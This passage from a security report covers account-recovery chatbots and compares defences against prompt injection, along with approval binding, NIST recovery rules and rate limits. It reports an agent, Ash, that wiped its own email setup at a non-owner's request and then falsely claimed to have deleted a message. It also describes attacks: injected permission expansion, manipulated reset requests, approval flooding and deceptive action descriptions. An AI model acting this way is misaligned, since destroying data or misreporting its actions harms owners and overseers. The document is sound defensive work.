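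| PRISM | Software, from experiments in a sandbox | In advance, with a choice of role for each session | A realistic sandbox and stable types of task |
| Elastic least privilege | The agent's owner and the company's security staff | In advance, with loans during the task | Prices that the model takes into account |

Plan-then-execute designs are stricter because the agent chooses its steps before it reads anything an outsider could have written. CaMeL, for example, derives the sequence of actions from the user's request and prevents untrusted data from changing it. For Ana, the plan would be to read the order and change the address, and Ben's note could not add an invoice to that plan. But the plan would not include a refund either, so the agent would have to stop and make a new plan when it found the parcel in the warehouse. Shi and colleagues object that CaMeL requires changes to the agent's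 internal design and makes it complete fewer tasks. In tests by Luo and colleagues, CaMeL completed 77.1% of tasks, slightly more than Progent's 76.3%.

### When the customer is the attacker

Progent, RACG and PRISM all assume that the attacker hides instructions in data the agent reads. Shi and colleagues state that the user's request is always benign, and Iyer and Babu state that the attacker cannot change the user's goal. These assumptions suit a personal assistant, whose user has no reason to attack himself, but on Instagram the attackers were the users.

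If Ben asks a chatbot protected by Progent to send a reset link for `ana_r` to his own email address, the model that writes the policy may treat this as the task and allow `send_reset_link` for exactly that username and address. The enforcer would then let the call through, even though the policy is very narrow. Surapani and colleagues raise a related concern that a manipulated request could lead PAuth to authorize more than the user intended.

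Each method can stop Ben only by relying on something that doesn't come from his message. Progent lets a company add fixed rules that a generated policy cannot override, such as one that forbids sending a reset link to an address that isn't on file. With RACG, an engineer could require a fact that only the account system can establish. PRISM would give Ben the account-recovery role as soon as he typed that he was locked out. That is the correct role for the request, so his attempt would fail only if the role's tools were safe for anyone to use. A company that narrows permissions for each task therefore still needs tools that take the account from the session and the address from its records.

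### Refused calls

A policy that is too narrow blocks requests from honest customers. If the completion rates found by Luo and colleagues carried over to a support desk with 10,000 requests a day, PRISM would cause about 120 more failures a day than full access, and Progent about 310 more. Human workers would probably have to help those customers, so a company would notice the extra work quickly.

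Loosening the policies isn't a simple fix. *Trust Is Not a Score* cites a study in which leading models had to infer the permissions a task needed. They left out necessary permissions and also granted unused or sensitive ones. Telling such a model to be more generous or more cautious won't improve it much. Surapani and colleagues therefore want researchers to measure wrongful refusals, the burden on users and delay, as well as attacks stopped. They add that the field has not agreed on such criteria.

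### Attacks that adapt to the defence

A fixed set of injections may understate what an attacker could do after studying the defence, so Shi and colleagues also tried three attacks aimed at Progent's update step. The first injected an instruction for the policy-writing model to allow every tool. The second injected a request for the specific tools the attack needed. The third used AgentVigil, a program that searches automatically for injections that work. Progent approved every expansion of permissions during these tests, but the attacks' success rate rose only slightly.

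The assumption of automatic approval may be close to how people behave. Parkinson and colleagues cite a company whose users approved 93% of their coding agent's permission requests. The result is therefore encouraging, though designers rarely attack their own defence as hard as others would. Iyer and Babu's forged authorizations, also a kind of adaptive attack, removed RACG's advantage over the shortest-route method.

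Some attacks use only actions that the policy allows. Shi and colleagues excluded two AgentDojo attacks that persuade the agent to book a different but legitimate hotel, because no rule about permissions would prevent them. Ben could try a similar attack by writing a false "corrected address" in his note on the order. Progent would block it if the policy allowed only the address that Ana typed. But if Ana had written, "Send it to the pickup point the seller suggested", the address would have to come from Ben's note, and the enforcer couldn't tell an honest suggestion from a dishonest one. The shop would have to show Ana the address and ask her to confirm it before redirecting the parcel.

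## Independent confirmation for sensitive actions

Ana can confirm a delivery address because she has logged in. Suppose instead that she is locked out, her old employer has shut down the email address on her account, and her old phone number belongs to someone else. A reset tool that sends links only to contacts on file can't help her. To let her back in, the company has to accept a new email address from someone whose identity it can't confirm, which is what the Instagram attackers wanted.

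A chatbot should not be able to carry out a sensitive action alone. Separation of duties is the rule that no single person or program may complete such an action from start to finish. In an accounts department, for example, one clerk enters a payment and another releases it. A step-up check is an extra proof of identity or approval that a system requires for sensitive actions but not routine ones, such as the code a bank asks for before a customer pays someone new.

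### When a second check is independent

Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, argue that an approval protects against a compromised agent only if the agent can't produce the approval itself and the approval covers exactly the action that follows. They consider where a proof comes from more important than how many proofs there are. If a victim types a password and a one-time code into the same fake login page, the attacker gets both.

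On a support desk, a second check should use a different conversation, different evidence and different code from the first. If both checks accept a customer's date of birth as proof of identity, someone with one leaked customer record can pass both. A single bug can also defeat both checks if they use the same function to compare email addresses.

Case 1 in *Agents of Chaos* shows that asking for approval twice may not prevent a destructive action. A researcher who did not own the agent Ash told it a made-up password by email, then asked it to delete the message. Ash had no tool for deleting email, so it eventually offered to reset its whole email setup, which it called the "nuclear" option. The researcher approved, then approved again when Ash asked for confirmation. Shapira and colleagues report that Ash then wiped its local email setup, which its owner had to reinstall by hand. The message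 was still in the mailbox on the email provider's website. Both approvals came from the person who had made the request, in the same conversation, and nobody asked the owner.

The agents in Case 15 looked for a second source, but it was the Discord account that was supposedly stolen. They reached the right answer because the story was false. If it had been true, the thief would have answered the question.

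### What NIST would require of Ana

NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) tie the evidence needed to recover an account to the strength of its login. NIST wrote them for government services, so an online shop can choose other rules, but they are a useful reference.

If an account supports only a password, one recovery code is enough, whether saved, sent to an address on file or sent to a trusted contact. If the account supports two-factor login, the service must require one of the following:

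- two recovery codes obtained by different methods
- one recovery code and one factor the owner still has, such as her password
- a repeat of the identity check from enrolment, if she completed one

Ana's account uses two factors. If she printed a recovery code and remembers her password, she qualifies for account recovery. If she has forgotten the password, she also needs a code from a trusted contact. If she has no code or contact and the shop never checked her identity, she has no option left. NIST lets services add methods such as help from a support agent, but read strictly, its rules still require one of the codes if the service never checked the user's identity.

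A passport can prove that the person asking is called Ana, but the shop has nothing to compare the passport with if it never recorded who opened `ana_r`.

NIST also applies a form of independence to warnings. The service must notify the owner of every account recovery at all their notification addresses, though it can usually leave out postal ones. It must also send a letter if the recovery code went to the owner's only non-postal notification address, because an attacker who controlled that mailbox would otherwise receive both the code and the warning. The notice must explain how to object.

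### A recovery flow for lost contacts

If Ana has her saved code and password, the shop can let her in at once and send the notices. If it also wants to help customers who have neither, it would be accepting weaker evidence than NIST does, and the rest of the process has to make up for some of that weakness.

The chatbot opens a recovery case with Ana's username and the new email address she wants to use, and can do nothing else to the account. A separate identity service then sends her to its own page, where it compares an identity document with the name on her past payments. It also mails a code to the postal address where she has received parcels for years. NIST would not count that address unless she had confirmed it as a recovery address, and the shop must make sure that no chatbot can change it. The service emails another code to the new address, but only to confirm that it works.

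Next, the account system notifies every old contact, including any that someone removed in the past month, because a thief may have replaced Ana's contacts with his own. The system then waits seven days. NIST says recovery may involve "extended waiting times" but doesn't specify a length. If someone objects or logs in normally during the wait, a trained worker decides the case. An objection shouldn't cancel the recovery automatically, since the person objecting may be the thief.

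The costs below are rough guesses.

| Step | Cost to Ana | Cost to Ben |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot opens a case | Two minutes | Two minutes |
| The identity service checks a document and posts a code | Fifteen minutes, then several days for the letter | A forged document in Ana's name and access to her post |
| The account system notifies old contacts | Nothing | The risk that she sees the notice and objects |
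| The case waits | A week without her account | A week in which she can stop him |
| A worker decides a disputed case | More delay, and perhaps a phone call | Questions from someone who expects fraud |

Most of these steps take Ana time, but Ben also needs things he doesn't have. The steps make the attack hard to repeat, because he needs a new document and a new letterbox for each account. Saxe, writing for IDPro, a professional body for identity specialists, notes that checks in the physical world are open to fraud but much harder to attack at scale.

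The notice and the wait protect an account only if someone reads the notice. Suppose an owner with a working contact has a 30% chance of seeing it each day. Her chance of missing it for seven days is 0.7^7, or about 8%. If 10% of the accounts Ben targets have no working contacts, his overall chance of going unnoticed is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.08, or about 17%. Doubling the wait to 14 days lowers this only to about 11%, because a longer wait doesn't protect the accounts with no working contacts.

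Ana's account is now one of those accounts. If Ben tries to recover it before she does, the notice goes to a closed mailbox and a stranger's phone, so the identity check is her only protection. Ben can also look for accounts that seem abandoned. A company should therefore make the identity check strong enough to protect the account even if nobody reads the notice.

### Binding the approval to the action

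The worker who decides a disputed case needs to know exactly what will happen after approval. In many systems, the agent writes the description the worker sees, so a manipulated agent can describe one action and request another.

Kodathala and colleagues built a system called Agent Step-Up (ASU) to prevent this:

1. The agent sends its tool call to a gateway, a program on a separate machine that the agent can't control.
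2. The gateway writes the call and all its arguments in a standard form, Δ. It then computes a digest h = H(Δ), a short fingerprint that changes if anything in Δ changes.
3. The gateway builds the approval screen from Δ. The agent's explanation appears only in a box marked as untrusted.
4. The approver's phone signs a message containing h, using a passkey, a secret key registered for that person.
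5. The gateway runs the call it stored in step 2, and runs it only once. If the agent resubmits the call with different arguments, the digests don't match and the gateway refuses.

European payment rules already require something similar. The code a customer uses to approve a remote payment must be tied to the amount and recipient, and the customer must see both.

Software for building agents often lacks this protection. Kodathala and colleagues audited ten such products. In four of the eight approval mechanisms where they could measure the link between approval and action, someone could change the action after a person had approved it. They could test whether seven mechanisms limited floods of approval requests, and none did.

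As the design predicts, swapping the arguments after approval never succeeded in simulated attacks against ASU, which ties the approval to the exact action. It always succeeded when the approval covered only the session. On 609 pairs of tasks and attacks from the AgentDojo benchmark, the agent's false descriptions succeeded 54% of the time when the approver saw only the agent's text, and 3% of the time with ASU's trusted screen. These figures assume an approver who compares the screen with the task. When a simulated approver believed the agent's explanation whenever it was visible, the attacks succeeded 54% of the time even with ASU. Removing the explanation lowered this to 5%.

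Fifteen language models also acted as approvers. They refused 30% of attacks when they saw only the agent's description and 98% when they saw the trusted screen. The screen also led them to refuse 16% of harmless requests, up from none. Most of these refusals came from a flaw in the test, whose messages contained placeholder text that the models treated as suspicious. Without those refusals, the rate would be about 2%.

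No people took part, so the results don't show how often a support worker would catch an attack. The researchers tested a defence they had designed themselves, and their scripted attacker used only one technique in each scenario. They report that approving on a separate phone gave no measurable benefit over a trusted screen on the agent's computer. This was predictable because no experiment let the attacker take over that computer's display, so the case for the phone depends on reasoning and proofs rather than attack results.

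ASU can't fix Ana's problem directly. Its formal proofs assume that only the rightful owner can register the first passkey for an account, and Ana needs to register a new one because she has lost access to everything else. The shop could still use ASU for the worker's approval. The screen might show that approval will add one new email address to `ana_r`, remove two old contacts and end all sessions. That would stop a manipulated chatbot from putting Ben's address into Ana's case after the worker's approval.

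Comparing the request with the screen would not reveal that Ben had opened the case himself, because he asked to add his address to `ana_r` and the screen would show exactly that. The 98% result comes from attacks in which the action differed from what the user wanted, so it doesn't suggest that a language model could decide who owns an account. The worker also needs to get the identity check results directly from the identity service.

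### Applying Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) gives developers a quick way to tell when an agent needs such approval. Under the rule, until researchers can reliably detect prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these three properties in one session: untrustworthy input (A), access to sensitive systems or private data (B), and the ability to change something or communicate externally (C). Elastic least privilege keeps much the same three properties apart.

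An agent that needs all three should act only with a person's approval or "another reliable means of validation". Meta published the rule on 31 October 2025, less than five months before it released its support assistant worldwide.

A recovery chatbot that can send a link to any address has all three properties. Anyone can type into it (A), it can reach the account system (B), and the link lets someone change a password (C). The company can't remove A, because strangers have to be able to ask for help, but it can restrict C by sending links only to contacts on file. In Meta's example of an email assistant, an agent that can write only to trusted recipients counts as having just A and B.

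Ana's case requires a new address, so that restriction won't work. The recovery flow instead gives the chatbot only A and the rest to an identity service and an account system that don't use language models. Both can still make mistakes, but nobody can give them new instructions by typing in the chat.

The rule offers little protection against a faulty check. If Meta applied it to High Touch Support, the company could have regarded the comparison of email addresses as a reliable means of validation. The rule includes no way to establish that a check is reliable, and by Meta's account this check failed without prompt injection. Meta warns that the rule does not replace least privilege or protect against an agent's mistakes. The company also plans to research "oversight agents" that could take over approvals. Such an agent would need evidence from outside the chat, or a persuasive message could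 mislead both it and the agent it oversees.

### People who approve by habit

The objection that people click "approve" without reading is well founded. Parkinson and colleagues noted that users of one coding agent approved 93% of its requests, and Meta lists blind confirmation as a way its rule can fail.

Kodathala and colleagues modelled this by assuming that each request in a session makes approval of the next one more likely. Under their central assumptions, attacks succeeded in 62% of sessions when the system never asked for approval and 35% when it asked about everything. Asking only about payment amounts and new recipients lowered the rate to 31%, but most of the attacks that still succeeded used actions the system no longer asked about. The ranking of these three policies changes with the assumptions, so the results support asking less often only if the company picks the right actions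 to ask about.

A support desk can fairly easily pick which requests a worker should review. Suppose a worker approves all 10,000 of a shop's daily requests without looking, and 20 are fraudulent. The worker will be right 99.8% of the time, and a manager may never notice. If the worker instead sees only five disputed recoveries a day, and half are fraudulent on average, a worker who approves everything will be wrong about half the time. The manager can also add invented fraud cases and count how many the worker catches.

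An attacker can still try to wear the worker down with repeated requests. In the simulations, flooding a human approver with requests always succeeded when there were no limits. With ASU's limits on pending requests and a lockout after three refusals, it succeeded 45% to 60% of the time. A worker's approval should therefore never be enough to override a failed identity check.

### Whether delay defeats the purpose

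The week's wait applies only to customers who have lost every contact and can't meet NIST's standard. Someone who has forgotten a password still gets a link within seconds, and while Ana waits, the chatbot can still give everyone else the quick answers companies introduced it to give. Ana's realistic alternatives to the wait are a queue for manual review or permanent loss of her account.

Delay is more harmful when a thief already controls the account. If Ben took over Ana's account yesterday, a seven-day wait gives him another week with it. The shop can address this by requiring less proof to stop activity on an account than to grant access to it. NIST does the same for reports of lost or stolen authenticators. One authentication factor is enough to make the report, and NIST considers failing to disable a compromised authenticator usually worse than disabling a good one by mistake.

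The shop could therefore freeze payments and contact changes as soon as Ana gives reasonable evidence of theft, then take a week to decide who gets the account. Ben could abuse this by falsely reporting a theft to freeze Ana's account. The shop could limit this nuisance by letting the freeze expire after three days and requiring stronger evidence to repeat it.

### When the checks fail anyway

Rate limits reduce how many fraudulent attempts can succeed before anyone notices. A limit per chat does little against an attacker who can open thousands of chats, so the account system also needs a company-wide limit. If about 20 customers a day normally recover an account with a new address, the system could stop these recoveries after 60 in a day and alert someone. A fault lasting 30 days would then let attackers take over at most 1,800 accounts, even if nobody responded to the alerts. However,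 an attacker can use up the day's allowance and make honest customers wait.

Some events should trigger an alarm the first time they happen. By Meta's description, no reset link should have gone to an address that didn't match the one on file. A small separate program could have compared each link's destination with the owner's contacts and reported the first mismatch. Meta's total was 20,225 accounts over about 45 days, or roughly 450 a day, so even a daily report would have made a large difference. The program would have needed its own comparison code, since the same bug could otherwise have hidden the mismatches.

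Making changes reversible limits the harm from mistakes. For 30 days after a recovery, the shop could keep the old contacts on record, let their owner undo the change, and block large purchases and further contact changes. Undoing the change would restore Ana's email address, but not the privacy of any messages Ben had already read. The shop could therefore hide old messages and saved addresses for those 30 days, although this would also inconvenience Ana.

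Logs let the company find out which accounts to restore. NIST requires a record of when someone adds or changes an authenticator, and recommends recording the device or internet address involved. The account system should write this record itself, because a chatbot may report its own actions incorrectly. After Case 1, for example, Ash claimed to have deleted a message that was still there. ASU links its log entries so that someone without the gateway's secret key can't rewrite them unnoticed.

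An off switch stops further losses once someone has noticed the problem. It should disable the recovery action without turning off the whole chatbot, so customers can still get advice and report thefts. It must also cancel links already sent. Under NIST's limits, an emailed recovery code can remain valid for 24 hours, so a company that only turned off the tool could keep losing accounts for another day. Meta cancelled its outstanding links when it disabled High Touch Support. Someone also has to be available to use the switch at any hour, because a vulnerability may be discovered outside business hours, as Meta's was on a Sunday.
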